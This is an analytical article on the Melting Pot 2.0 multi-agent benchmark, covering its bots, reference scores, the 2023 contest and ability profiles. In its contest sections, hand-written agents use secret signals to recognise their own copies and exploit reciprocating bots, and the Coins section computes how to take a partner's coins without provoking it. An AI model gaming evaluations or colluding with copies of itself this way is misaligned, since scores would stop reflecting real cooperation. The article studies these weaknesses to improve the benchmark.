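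Trust also involves deciding whom to rely on and what to do when they let you down. A focal agent paired with a good partner never has to make these decisions. The partner also behaves well whether or not the focal agent has earned its trust, because it learned to do so from a penalty for crossing a line. A focal agent might score well by crossing the midline and eating the apples that the bot has left. If the bots trained only with others that avoided the tiles, they had little chance to learn how to respond to an agent that does this.

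The scenarios with hostile bots provide part of the missing check, because an agent that trusts everyone should do badly in them. Version 2.0 includes zappers that harvest sustainably but attack too readily to be good partners. An agent that worked with the good partners and defended itself against the zappers would show that it can tell the two apart. A researcher would have to watch who guarded the entrances to confirm this, because the high scores among the 2021 zappers show that returns alone are not enough evidence.

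The map alone does not test partnership. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it with four harvesters, each of which must collect an apple and avoid every zap. A player can do both without guarding an entrance or relying on anyone.

### A fairer solution that earns nothing extra

The recommended solution to *Closed* and *Partnership* leaves some players outside with few or no apples. Agapiou and colleagues point out that players could instead take turns harvesting, which might produce just as many apples and share them more equally. But this would require a great deal of trust, since a player that leaves the room has to rely on the others to let it back in. Agapiou and colleagues have never seen agents learn to take turns this way without special help.

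They also admit that the benchmark would not reward agents for taking turns, because the focal per-capita return is "insensitive to the distribution of rewards over players". If two of five focal players hold a room and eat 60 apples each while the other three eat none, the score is 24, the same as if all five take turns and eat 24 each. In practice, taking turns would probably score slightly lower because players lose time when they change places, even though it requires more of the trust that the game was designed to test.

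The equality measure $Q$ would show the difference if researchers calculated it for both groups, since it would be 0.4 for the focal players and 1 for the bots.

A more equal result would still not prove that the agents had cooperated. For *Commons Harvest*, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports the return of the worst-off agent and Nash welfare, which is based on the product of the agents' returns and so is low if any agent gets very little. A control learner that only rescaled its own reward, and had no information about the others, did best on both measures. The paper therefore does not treat high welfare in this game as evidence of cooperation. To find out whether agents were taking turns, a researcher would need to record who was in the room at each point in the episode and whether the players inside let the others in.

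## Collaborative Cooking and how capable the bots are

Bots in *Collaborative Cooking* have to carry out a recipe, whereas a good partner in *Commons Harvest* needs only a narrow habit. What researchers can learn about the focal players therefore depends on how well the bots cook. DeepMind deliberately varied this skill in version 2.0. It also got some of its strangest results in *Collaborative Cooking*, including scenarios in which a player choosing actions at random beat every trained agent.

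The game is based on Overcooked. Players fetch tomatoes from a dispenser, put them in a cooking pot, and carry the finished soup on a plate to a delivery point. Agapiou and colleagues took five two-player maps from work that Carroll and colleagues published in 2019, and added two maps for larger groups:

| Map | Players | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | 2 | The players work on separate sides, one near the tomatoes and the other near the delivery point |
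| Circuit | 2 | A counter fills the middle of the room, and passing food over it is faster than walking round |
| Cramped | 2 | The room is so small that players easily collide |
| Forced | 2 | One player has the tomatoes and plates, the other the pots and the delivery point |
| Ring | 2 | Players collide unless they walk round in the same direction |
| Figure Eight | 6 | Players must step into alcoves to let others through a narrow corridor |
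| Crowded | 9 | Only one player at a time fits through the gap between the two halves of the room |

### A chef, an apprentice and a partner that never moves

The most capable partner is a skilled chef that DeepMind trained with V-MPO. It appears on all five two-player maps and works well as long as the other player does its share. On *Cramped*, the chef concentrates on filling the pot, so the focal player should plate and deliver the soup, and step into the chef's path only when necessary. On *Forced*, the chef puts a tomato or plate on the counter whenever there is room, so the focal player has to clear the counter in time.

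The second partner, a "semi-skilled apprentice", appears on the same five maps. On *Cramped*, the focal player still has to plate and deliver the soup, and it must sometimes help with the tomatoes too.

The third partner never moves. The focal player has to realise that no help is coming and cook alone, which is slower but possible on *Asymmetric*, *Circuit* and *Cramped*. On *Cramped*, the motionless bot also blocks one dispenser. DeepMind left this partner out of *Forced*, where neither player can serve a dish alone, and out of *Ring*.

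On the two larger maps, the focal players are always in the majority. They meet a chef that works alone and relies on others to get out of its way, a pair of chefs that cooperate badly, or a single bot that does nothing.

A more capable bot usually makes a competitive game harder for the focal players, but it can make Collaborative Cooking easier. The chef bot does much of the work, while the motionless bot does none. The apprentice bot may be the most awkward partner of the three, because the focal player can neither rely on it nor ignore it.

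### A weaker partner from the same training run

DeepMind took the apprentice bots from the same population as the skilled chef, but from an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. Agapiou and colleagues credit earlier work on the cooking game with stressing the need to test agents with partners of varying skill and from different points in training. They cite *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), whose lead author, Strouse, also worked on Melting Pot 2.0.

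Checkpoints are an easy source of weaker partners, because a network cooks badly, then passably, before it learns to cook well. The map and recipe stay the same, and both bots come from one population, so a large gap between an agent's scores with the chef and with the apprentice suggests that the agent depends on a competent partner.

This method probably varies skill much more than style. If the chef walks clockwise round the *Ring* map, an apprentice from late in the same training run is likely to walk clockwise too, but less reliably. An agent could do well with both and still collide with a cook that goes the other way. The scenario descriptions also omit how many steps the apprentice trained for and how many dishes either bot can serve, so "skilled" and "semi-skilled" are only rough labels.

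The 2021 version had two cooking maps for four players and did not vary the bots' skill in this way. A counter divided one map so that nobody could complete a dish alone, and the bots there were V-MPO agents that had learned to coordinate. The bots on the other map were generalists that tried to do every task themselves and often got in the way.

### How random play beat every trained agent

DeepMind places its scores between those of two reference agents. A random agent, which picks each action with equal probability, gives a rough lower limit. An exploiter, which trains on its scenario for a billion steps, gives a rough upper limit. The baseline agents train for the same number of steps on the game itself.

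In the scenarios with the most competent cooks, the random agent did better than all the other agents. Agapiou and colleagues explain that it stayed out of the bots' way, while the trained agents interfered with them. An agent that moves at random rarely gets far in any direction, but a trained agent that has not learned to cook may have picked up a habit, such as standing at a dispenser, that obstructs a cook far more.

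This explanation is convincing for *Cramped* and *Ring*, where players easily collide, but less so for *Asymmetric*, where they are on separate sides and can't bump into each other. On *Forced*, the chef can't serve anything unless the focal player does its part, so a focal player that only kept out of the way would earn nothing. Agapiou and colleagues give the result for the cooking game as a whole, so the random agent's lead may have been large on some maps and negligible on others.

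If the explanation is right, the chefs are competent enough to serve soup with a partner that contributes almost nothing, at least on some maps, and the focal player shares in the reward. In that case, a fairly good score with a skilled chef doesn't show that an agent can cooperate, because it might only have kept out of the way. The motionless partner is a useful check, since an agent that has relied on the chef's work will earn nothing there.

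### Unable to cooperate, or unable to cook?

In 2021, no population scored above random play on either cooking map, even in training, when all the players were familiar. The 2022 baselines scored very close to random with the bots. These test scores alone don't show that agents fail to cope with unfamiliar partners, because an agent that can't cook with familiar partners has no skill to carry over to new ones.

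The cooking scores are probably low in large part because Agapiou and colleagues trained their baselines without a pseudo-reward for steps on the way to a finished dish. They warn readers of this themselves. Most earlier research on Overcooked used such a reward, and Melting Pot offers it too, but they left it off so that they could treat every game in the suite alike.

Without the pseudo-reward, beginners face the same problem as in *Capture the Flag*, because they get no reward until they complete the whole recipe. Suppose the recipe takes six steps in the right order, and a beginner has a one in ten chance of getting each step right. It would then complete the recipe about once in a million attempts, and until it did, it would have no way to learn that picking up a tomato is useful.

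The skilled chef and one of the baselines both learned with V-MPO, but only the chef can cook, so the algorithm doesn't explain the baseline's failure. The pseudo-reward is the most likely difference between them, though the scenario descriptions don't give the chef's training rewards.

Researchers can remove the confound by training with the pseudo-reward and switching it off for the test, as Agapiou and colleagues advise. If they left it on, an agent might score points for steps that never led to a meal. They should then compare the agent's scores in training, with the motionless partner, and with the two cooks. An agent that does well on the first two and badly on the third can cook but can't work with an unfamiliar partner. The published baselines performed too poorly for this comparison to be informative, and their scores should not be compared with results from studies that used the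 pseudo-reward.

### Where exploiters did no better than random

The exploiters ran into the same problem. They trained on the ordinary reward too, and with the motionless partner they did no better than random play on four maps. Across the whole suite, Agapiou and colleagues list sixteen such scenarios out of more than 250. They don't sort the list by cause, so the last column here is a judgement based on the rules of each game:

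| Scenarios | What the exploiter faced | Likely cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| *Clean Up* (1) | Three free riders | Selfish training |
| *Collaborative Cooking* (4) | One bot that never moves | Weak learning |
| *Commons Harvest: Closed* (1) | Two bots that zap others and harvest sustainably | Strong opponents, selfish training or both |
| *King of the Hill* (3) | Bots trained on the ordinary reward, or spawn campers | Strong opponents |
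| *Predator Prey: Random Forest* (1) | Life as a prey animal among five predators and seven other prey | Strong opponents |
| *Running with Scissors: Repeated* (5) | Opponents that it had to identify or that changed their choice | Weak learning |
| *Territory: Inside Out* (1) | Four aggressive neighbours | Strong opponents |

A strong opponent can stop an exploiter from learning anything. If a beginner loses whatever it does, its results don't show which actions came closest to working. Leibo and colleagues point out that ordinary self-play makes learning easier, because everyone starts out incompetent and the opposition improves at about the same rate as the learner. This may be why a V-MPO team trained by self-play nearly drew with V-MPO bots in the 2021 *King of the Hill*, although exploiters had trouble in that game. The bots were evidently too strong for a beginner to learn from, but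 no stronger than a team trained by self-play.

Selfish training is a different obstacle, even with opponents that are not difficult, such as the free riders in *Clean Up*. An exploiter that trains only for its own reward has no incentive to clean, and more practice would not change that.

The cooking failures are the clearest examples of weak learning. On *Asymmetric*, *Circuit* and *Cramped*, the exploiter shared the kitchen only with a partner that never did anything. It had no opponent and no other focal player whose interests it could neglect, yet it failed to learn the recipe in a billion steps.

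These three causes have different implications for the quality of the test. If the bots are too strong for a beginner, the scenario may still be a fair challenge for a well-trained population. If the exploiter was selfish, the scenario needs a better reference score. If the exploiter never learned the game, we can't infer anything about the bots from its failure.

### What OPRE learned and ACB did not

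The exploiters' results in *Running with Scissors: Repeated* depended heavily on the algorithm used to train them. DeepMind first used ACB, and those exploiters did no better than random in five of the nine scenarios. DeepMind then trained replacements with OPRE on those five, and Agapiou and colleagues report that they achieved strong results. The bots were the same both times, so they were already beatable when the ACB exploiters failed.

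ACB's failures resemble those of the 2021 exploiters. The exploiters could win in the three scenarios with a single kind of specialist, but failed when the opponent might be any of the three kinds or might change its choice during the episode. OPRE was designed for this second kind of situation.

The logic behind this is simple. Let $R(\pi \mid g)$ be the score that a policy $\pi$ earns against the bots $g$, and let $\hat{\pi}$ be the exploiter that DeepMind happened to train. Then

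$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi \mid g) \;\geq\; R(\hat{\pi} \mid g)$$

DeepMind uses exploiters' scores as a rough upper limit for other agents, but they are a lower limit on the best possible score against the bots, which may be much higher. A win by an exploiter therefore proves that the bots can be beaten, but after a loss they may still be beatable in a way that this algorithm did not find.

Simple arithmetic can sometimes reveal a weakness in a bot that training an exploiter does not. In one of the five scenarios, the bot counters the focal player's previous choice, so it loses to a player that cycles through the three options. In version 2.0, a clear win is worth 10 points. If both players pick up five items of their chosen type, the focal player earns about 3.9 points from each meeting it wins. Forty such wins would earn about 156 points, whereas a player whose choices bear no relation to the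 bot's would average about zero. A billion steps of training with ACB did not reveal this obvious weakness.

### How a weak reference agent distorts the scores

DeepMind converts each population's return in a scenario into a performance score:

$$s = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

$R$ is the population's focal per-capita return, and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns that any agent earned in the scenario, including the random agent and the exploiter. The worst agent scores 0 and the best scores 1.

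In an invented scenario, the random agent earns 20 points, a trained population 26 and a successful exploiter 80. The population's performance score is 6/60, or 0.1. If the exploiter had failed and earned only 20, the population's 26 would be the highest score, and its performance score would be 6/6, or 1. It would appear to have mastered the scenario without any change in its behaviour. Agapiou and colleagues warn that failed exploiters make the published scores look artificially high in this way.

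A random agent that scores very badly has a similar effect. In the two-player game *Coins*, random play earned a large negative return, which made every trained population look good by comparison. But when Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

Trained agents do not always beat random play. In *Territory: Rooms*, one scenario puts a single focal player among eight bots that do nothing, so that player can claim as many walls as it likes. The random agent did better than some of the trained agents, though worse than most. Since the bots offered no resistance, the agents that did worse than random must have failed because of habits they had learned among active neighbours, or because they had not learned the game well.

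A better measure of the bots' ability would need several exploiters that use different learning algorithms and share rewards where the game requires cooperation. In competitive games, the exploiters could start from agents already trained by self-play. Researchers could also fill every slot with bots and publish the results. Pairing two skilled chef bots, for example, would show how much soup a competent pair can serve on each map, which tests with exploiters and random agents have not shown.

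### Bots that are weak by design, and bots that are just weak

At least eleven scenarios in version 2.0 have bots that do nothing, five in the cooking game and six in the *Territory* games. The *Territory* scenarios come in pairs. One puts a single inert bot in a group of focal players, and the other puts a single focal player in a group of inert bots. According to Agapiou and colleagues, a population that does well only in the first has probably failed to respond to the opportunity an inert neighbour offers. These bots have no skill, but they are useful because their behaviour is completely predictable.

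*Predator Prey: Open* varies its bots' strategy. Prey can eat apples, worth 1 point each, or acorns, worth 18. An acorn takes a long time to eat, and the prey can't move while eating it. Focal predators first meet basic prey and then "smarter" prey, which carry acorns back to tall grass where predators can't follow. The smarter prey are harder to catch because they have a better plan. This difference is visible on screen and much easier to describe than the differences between the cooking game's chef and apprentice.

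Other bots are weak at the main skill their game requires. In *Hidden Agenda*, a social deduction game, four crewmates collect gems while one impostor, whose identity they don't know, tries to freeze them. If another player sees the impostor fire, everyone goes to a room to vote on whom to remove. In one scenario, a focal impostor faces bot crewmates that Agapiou and colleagues describe as "not particularly good at voting or detecting the impostor". In another, focal crewmates face a bot impostor that does little to avoid being seen.

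A focal impostor that wins this game may therefore have learned to chase and freeze its victims without learning to deceive anyone. The gullible bots in *Running with Scissors*, which Agapiou and colleagues also call weak, present the same problem. Unlike the inert bots, these bots are supposed to respond intelligently, and their weakness makes the test easier to pass without making its results easier to interpret. Melting Pot's bots for detecting lies are much less demanding opponents than its bots for fighting over a hill, which are very strong.

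### The promise of better bots

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues expected this problem to shrink. They argued that because the bots are trained agents, better learning algorithms would also produce better bots, and Melting Pot would improve as new populations were trained with the latest methods.

Version 2.0.0 partly fulfilled this promise by replacing every bot from the first release and adding the cooking apprentices, the smarter prey and many of the scripted opponents. But most of the bots still came from familiar algorithms. The scenario descriptions mainly list ACB, the successor to the A3C used in 2021, and V-MPO, which DeepMind had also used for bots that year. Better scenario design contributed more to the new bots than new learning methods did.

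The test seems to have stayed much the same since the 2022 report. On the project page, Leibo and colleagues claim hardly more scenarios than they did in that report, and they refer readers to it for evaluation results. DeepMind could still have replaced some bots without changing the number of scenarios. The software has reached at least version 2.3.1, according to its download page, but a higher version number doesn't mean that anyone retrained a bot. Leibo and colleagues also say on the project page that they plan to maintain the suite and extend it to more kinds of social interaction.

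Keeping the same bots lets researchers test whether this year's agents are better than last year's. Each time DeepMind replaces the bots, new scores can no longer be compared with earlier ones, as happened between 2021 and 2022. DeepMind could introduce stronger bots without losing this comparison by adding new scenarios and keeping the old ones, but the suite would be larger and evaluations would take longer.

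If the bots stay fixed while the agents improve, the effects will differ from game to game. The hill fighters will gradually become easier to beat, so a good score against them will mean less. The motionless cook will be as useful as ever. The careless impostor is already a poor test of whether an agent can detect deception, and this will become more obvious as the focal agents improve.

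## The 2023 contest and what scores against held-out bots measured

Most of the scores so far came from agents that DeepMind itself trained, and it had no reason to look for tricks that would beat its bots. In autumn 2023, a contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gave outsiders an incentive to find them. Researchers from the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind offered $10,000 in prizes for the agents with the highest focal returns on four substrates: *Allelopathic Harvest*, *Clean Up*, *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix* and *Territory: Rooms*.

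The organizers expected high scores to require cooperation. Their announcement, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, describes settings in which "agents must engage in cooperative behaviour" to earn a high return per head. The contest therefore also tested the scenarios, since it would show whether entrants had to build cooperative agents to score well.

### New scenarios, but perhaps not new bots

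In *Melting Pot Contest* (2024), Trivedi, Khan and colleagues describe a test in three phases. They scaled each score so that 0 was the worst baseline result and 1 the best:

| Phase | Scenarios | What entrants received | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams scoring above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | Code, details of the bots, and scores | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice generalization | 12 of the 51 hidden | Scores only | 20 | 23 | 8 |
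| Final evaluation | All 51 hidden | Nothing until the end | 80 | 23 | 8 |

The public scenarios included most of the bots described in earlier sections, such as green and red planters, *Clean Up* reciprocators, grim reciprocators and the aggressors of *Territory*. AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* allowed entrants to "implement, train, and design agents in their preferred manner", so they could write an agent by hand or train it against the public bots.

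For the last two phases, entrants had neither the code nor any details of the bots. But the final test included the twelve scenarios from the practice phase, so part of it was not new. The practice phase lasted ten days and allowed two submissions a day, so a team could see up to twenty sets of scores and adjust its agents after each. The contest page on AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, described the practice scenarios as coming from the "same distribution" as the final test, which suggests a separate sample, but Trivedi and colleagues write that they drew the twelve from the 51.

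It is less clear whether the organizers made new bots. According to Trivedi and colleagues, the contest's bots were either identical to the existing ones or built by the same methods. The hidden scenarios varied the number of focal players, the mode and the mixture of bots. None of these changes requires a new network, since a designer can edit a puppet's script or mix bots that used to appear separately. The combinations were new, but the contest report doesn't give the number of bots trained for the final test.

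Eight teams beat the best baseline in every phase, which may suggest that they did more than fit their agents to the public scenarios. This evidence is weaker if the hidden scenarios closely resembled the public ones, and Trivedi and colleagues suspect that they were more similar than intended. A score above 1 is also easier to get where the baselines were poor, as in *Clean Up*.

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate program for each game instead of training its agents, and improved the programs by watching how they did in different scenarios. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, its agents collect "defect" tokens if any are in view and "cooperate" tokens otherwise.

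The organizers also found that teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, and that this was worse with hand-written agents than with trained ones. The contest therefore showed fairly clearly that agents could score very well without cooperating well with unfamiliar co-players.

### Inferring abilities from scores

A ranking by average score doesn't show which skills an entry had. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to infer those skills from the scores of 26 submissions, made by twelve teams, in individual scenarios. The organizers had already labelled each of the 51 hidden scenarios for the presence or absence of 16 cooperative demands, including reciprocity, forgiveness and convention following.

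A measurement layout is a statistical model that links such demands to an agent's abilities. It works somewhat like marking an exam where each question needs a known set of skills. A student who does well except on questions that need algebra is probably weak at algebra.

For each demand $j$, the entry has an unknown ability $\theta_j$ between 0 and 1. It also has a base chance $\rho$, which the model uses whenever a demand is absent. If $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when scenario $i$ makes demand $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the expected score is

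$$\Lambda_i = \prod_j \left[ (1 - \delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j \right]$$

Each demand contributes one factor, which is the ability if the demand is present and the base chance if it is absent. Because the factors are multiplied, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another.

Take an invented entry and a model with only two demands, visiting and reciprocity:

| Scenario | Average score | What it implies |
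|---|---|---|
| Neither demand | 0.81 | $\rho^2 = 0.81$, so $\rho = 0.9$ |
| Visiting only | 0.72 | $0.9\,\theta_V = 0.72$, so $\theta_V = 0.8$ |
| Reciprocity only | 0.45 | $0.9\,\theta_R = 0.45$, so $\theta_R = 0.5$ |
| Both | Not yet tested | Prediction: $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$ |

Real scores are noisy and most scenarios make several demands or none, so nobody can solve for the abilities one at a time like this. Tešić and colleagues use Bayesian inference instead. They start by treating every value of an ability as equally likely, then compute which combinations of values best fit all the scores. This gives a range of plausible values for each ability.

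They didn't use all 16 demands. Some were duplicates, with "teaching" and "sanctioning", for example, attached to exactly the same scenarios. Of the 13 that remained, they kept the seven that went with lower scores, on the grounds that a demand ought to make a scenario harder. These are the estimates for the submission with the best aggregate score in the contest report:

| Demand | Estimated ability | 94 per cent interval |
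|---|---|---|
| Visiting | 0.97 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Forgiveness | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.97 |
| Teaching | 0.77 | 0.61 to 0.93 |
| Convention following | 0.57 | 0.52 to 0.62 |
| Prosocial newcomers | 0.42 | 0.30 to 0.55 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.38 to 0.45 |
| Time pressure | 0.39 | 0.31 to 0.48 |
| None of these (base chance) | 0.84 | 0.83 to 0.84 |

The entry appears to do very well as a visitor but reciprocate poorly. The estimates for forgiveness and teaching are imprecise because few scenarios require them.

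### How well the layouts predict

Tešić and colleagues averaged each entry's scores over blocks of five episodes, fitted a layout to 80 per cent of the blocks and used it to predict the rest. For most entries, the layout did better than guessing the entry's average score. XGBoost and TabPFN, two general-purpose prediction methods that produce no ability profile, were slightly more accurate.

For several entries, however, neither the layouts nor the other methods predicted much. Tešić and colleagues therefore interpret only the profiles of entries for which the layout explained more than a quarter of the variation in test scores ($R^2$ above 0.25). This threshold is low, since it can leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained.

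An earlier layout, in the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, gives an idea of the size of the errors. It covered eight entries, and its features were the four substrates and four labels such as "visitor" and "defense". On scores scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared error averages 0.055 for guessing each entry's mean, 0.026 for the layout and 0.013 for XGBoost. (These averages are calculated from the eight individual results; the appendix gives 0.042, 0.025 and 0.012.) Compared with guessing the mean, the layout removed roughly half of the error and XGBoost about three quarters.

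The predictions in the 2025 study were also easier than they may sound, because the layout had already used other episodes of the same scenarios. An entry tested for 80 episodes has 16 blocks for each of the 51 scenarios, or 816 in all. The training set contained 653, which is not a multiple of 16, as it would be if every scenario had gone entirely into one set or the other. The results therefore don't show how well the layout would predict a score with bots it has no data on, which someone choosing an agent for a new setting would want to know.

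### What the profiles say about cooperation

Tešić and colleagues report that high-scoring entries were stronger than low-scoring ones in some abilities, but some lower-scoring entries were clearly better at reciprocity and convention following. The entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure. The high scorers differed most consistently from the rest in their base chance. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no extra reward.

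The conclusion is plausible, given what the organizers saw happen to the bots, but the base chance is weak evidence for it. When the six demands that went with higher scores dropped out of the model, a scenario with only those demands was treated as having none. An entry that was good at those kinds of cooperation would get a high base chance as a result. The base chance also enters the prediction for every scenario that lacks at least one of the seven demands, so an entry that does well overall will tend to have a high base chance, whatever the reason for its success.

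The abilities should be interpreted with the same caution. The formula gives the entry in the table an expected score of about 0.29 when a scenario has none of the seven demands, 0.33 when visiting is the only demand, and 0.14 when reciprocating is the only demand. Its expected score is higher with visiting than with no demands, so "visiting" can't simply be an extra difficulty that the entry has learned to overcome.

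Its low figure for reciprocity may partly reflect the game. The public scenarios with reciprocating bots were all in *Clean Up* and the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and in the contest report's earlier analysis this entry was among the worst at the *Prisoner's Dilemma*. An agent that plays one game badly will seem to lack whatever abilities that game is labelled as testing. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't model the effect of substrates because they had too little data.

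A more basic limit is that the layout's only measure of an agent's play is the focal return. If an agent earns a lot by taking advantage of reciprocating bots, the layout's estimate of its reciprocity rises. To find out how an entry earned its score, someone has to watch it play.

### Lining up in Clean Up

When the organizers watched *Clean Up*, they found focal agents that began each episode by lining up at an agreed place, which showed them which players belonged to their own population. The agents then started cleaning the river, which prompted the reciprocating bots to clean too, and left to eat apples while the bots kept cleaning. The focal agents can all leave the river only if there are enough bots to keep one another cleaning.

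The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* doesn't name the team, but in it two of the top six teams describe a line-up of this kind, which both wrote by hand. Marlshmallows' agents go to the west wall and stand side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others become full-time harvesters. One cleaner leaves to eat once it has seen at least two other players in the water during the last 20 steps, and the other leaves once it has seen at least three. Both also leave if they have seen no dirt for 20 steps, and they return to the river if they find no apples.

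The team monkey_king has its agents in line by step 30 and assigns jobs based on how many focal agents there are. With three, one cleans and two eat. With four or more, one always cleans, another cleans when apples are scarce, and the rest eat.

There is a good case for calling this social skill. The agents don't know beforehand how many of their own kind will be present, so they find out and divide the work accordingly. The protocol requires this because it draws focal players independently, which prevents them from relying on fixed jobs. The agents adjust when others are cleaning, and they get the river cleaned, which many trained populations never managed. People use uniforms and greetings for similar purposes, and volunteer crews agree on meeting points. Trivedi and colleagues say that the result isn't necessarily antisocial.

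The first argument for calling it exploitation is that the line is a signal, like a password, that a programmer gave to every focal agent before the game. The agents treat a stranger who would share the cleaning as an outsider if it doesn't know where to stand at step 35. Agents from Marlshmallows and monkey_king would probably fail to recognise each other, even though both use the same idea. The bots, meanwhile, keep cleaning for players who have stopped, which a person in their place would soon notice.

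Both descriptions seem right, but they apply to different relationships. The focal agents coordinate well with each other, but they are all copies of the same program. With the bots, they exploit a fixed weakness. Neither behaviour is much evidence that the agents could work out a fair division of labour with somebody new, although a high score in this scenario might seem to show that.

Two changes to the scenario would help distinguish between the readings. The evaluator could fill the focal slots with agents from different teams, which would share no password, and could add bots that join the line and then refuse to clean. An agent with real social skill should recover from either change by watching what its partners do after the opening.

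### Telling friends from bots

The same technique looks much less innocent in *Territory: Rooms*. Marlshmallows' agents start by turning and firing the wall-claiming beam in a set sequence. They treat any neighbour that doesn't do the same as a bot, take over walls that bots have claimed, and try to zap any bot within reach. Agents that come into view later have to identify themselves by firing the beam. In one episode the organizers describe, two focal agents removed the only bot and then shared the territory peacefully.

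Other teams also wanted their agents to tell focal players from bots. A team called rookie had its agents paint only the middle of each wall at the start, as a sign to one another. In *Allelopathic Harvest* it planned to have them turn blue, an unpopular colour, but it had mixed up blue and red and noticed only on the last day. MeltingTeam believed the best strategy in the *Prisoner's Dilemma* was to cooperate with focal players and defect against bots. It couldn't find a way to tell the two apart using images, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone.

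Several teams had this idea because the contest rewarded it. The focal return rises when a focal player takes points from bots, but not when it takes them from another focal player. Each team also supplied every focal player in an episode and could submit a single agent to fill all the slots, so a secret sign between copies could raise its score a lot. The organizers admit that they had expected trained agents not to exploit the difference between focal players and bots, and hadn't considered what people writing programs by hand would do.

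### Bots that anyone can download

A secret test set protects a benchmark because nobody can prepare for questions they haven't seen. Melting Pot has much less of this protection, because anyone can install the scenarios that Leibo and colleagues call "held-out". A developer can train agents against the bots, build practice partners that imitate them, or study their behavior and program a response to it.

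In the 2023 contest, MeltingTeam added public bots to its training and found that they slowed training without helping much. It also tried training on a different scenario in each episode, but the rewards varied so widely that learning became unstable. The team gave up on both methods, partly for lack of time, so another team might have had more success with them.

Knowing how the bots behaved seems to have been more useful. Team rookie writes that the grim reciprocators encouraged it to defect in the *Prisoner's Dilemma*. It also added a selfish player to its *Clean Up* training because it expected selfish bots. Marlshmallows improved its programs by studying one scenario after another. The zero-shot rule doesn't prevent this, because a designer can know what kind of partner to expect even if the agent first meets the bot in the test.

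The hidden scenarios were the organizers' main protection. They would have stopped an agent from memorizing how to beat one particular bot, but they were less effective against a program written for a whole family of bots, such as reciprocators with slightly different thresholds. The organizers also removed sample videos from the public leaderboard, but AIcrowd explains that this was to keep entrants from seeing one another's tactics, and it did not hide the public bots.

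After the contest, Trivedi and colleagues recommended more varied scenarios. They also wanted rankings based on each substrate separately, because the top two teams did very well on some games and very badly on others. To discourage agents from preying on bots, they suggested using several measures of welfare, including the bots' own returns. Tešić and colleagues recommend more careful labelling of the demands, fewer duplicates, and more scenarios for each demand, so that weaknesses in the test are harder to exploit.

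More varied scenarios would help only while they stayed unfamiliar. Trivedi and colleagues said they would publish all of the contest's scenarios, including the 51 hidden ones. Once they do, the next contest will need new ones. But if the scenarios stayed secret permanently, outsiders couldn't check the bots' scripts for mistakes like the threshold in *Clean Up* that two focal players apparently can't reach. As a compromise, organizers could publish each set of bots after one contest and train a new set for the next. This would take more work than rearranging the old bots, but it would come closer to testing agents with unfamiliar co-players.

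## Coins and whether different bots pose different tests

New bots broaden a benchmark only if they require the focal players to do something new. *Coins* has seven scenarios and bots with six different habits, but its designers recommend just two ways of playing against them.

Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced Coins in 2017. Two players walk around a room in which coins appear from time to time at random places. Each player has a colour, and every new coin is equally likely to match either player. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin matches the other player, that player loses 2. A cooperator takes only the coins that match its own colour, and a defector takes every coin it can reach.

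Suppose one coin of each colour appears, the players pick up both, and two players who want the same coin are equally likely to reach it first. Two cooperators earn 1 point each. Two defectors pick up one coin each on average, but half the time each loses 2 points because the other takes its coin, so both average 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector averages 1.5 and the cooperator −0.5, so the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

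An episode lasts at least 300 steps, then may end at random every 100 steps. Agapiou and colleagues give the chance of ending as 0.05 per cent, which would make the average episode about 200,000 steps long. They probably meant 5 per cent, for an average of roughly 2,300. Either way, a player doesn't know when the episode will end, so it can't cooperate until just before the end and then defect, as it could in the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma.

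### Seven scenarios and two answers

The table gives the bots' rules and the best response that Agapiou and colleagues state for each:

| Bot | What the bot does | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Takes only its own coins | Defect |
| Defector | Takes every coin | Defect |
| Cooperator or defector | Plays as one or the other | Defect |
| Generous reciprocator | Cooperates, but defects for 150 steps if the focal player takes three of its coins within 150 steps | Cooperate |
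| Harsh reciprocator | Cooperates, but defects for 100 steps if the focal player takes one of its coins | Cooperate |
| Generous strong reciprocator | Has the generous bot's limit, but punishes by going after the focal player's coins for 75 steps and then defecting for 75 | Cooperate |
| Harsh strong reciprocator | Has a limit of one coin, and punishes by going after the focal player's coins for 50 steps and then defecting for 50 | Cooperate |

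The focal player should defect against both the cooperator and the defector, although the two bots behave very differently. Neither reacts to what the focal player does, so it can take their coins without retaliation. A population that always defects acts as recommended in three scenarios, even if it has learned nothing about its partners, and one that never defects does so in the other four.

The scenario with either a cooperator or a defector adds no information about a trained agent if it uses the same two bots as the separate scenarios. The agent remembers nothing from earlier episodes, so its expected score in that scenario is the average of its expected scores with the cooperator and with the defector, weighted by how often each appears.

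### Taking two coins in every 150 steps

Agapiou and colleagues advise the focal player to cooperate with the generous reciprocator by "collecting only coins that match its own color". Under the rules as written, the focal player can probably do better, because the bot ignores the loss of two coins in any 150-step period. The focal player can take two of the bot's coins, wait until 150 steps have passed since it took the first, and then take two more without provoking the bot.

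The gain depends on how often coins appear. With an invented rate of one coin every ten steps, 15 coins appear in 150 steps, and half of them match the focal player. Full cooperation earns it 7.5 points. Taking two of the bot's coins as well raises this to 9.5, or 27 per cent more. The bot's earnings fall from 7.5 to 1.5, because it misses two coins and loses 4 points, but the focal per-capita return does not include this loss.

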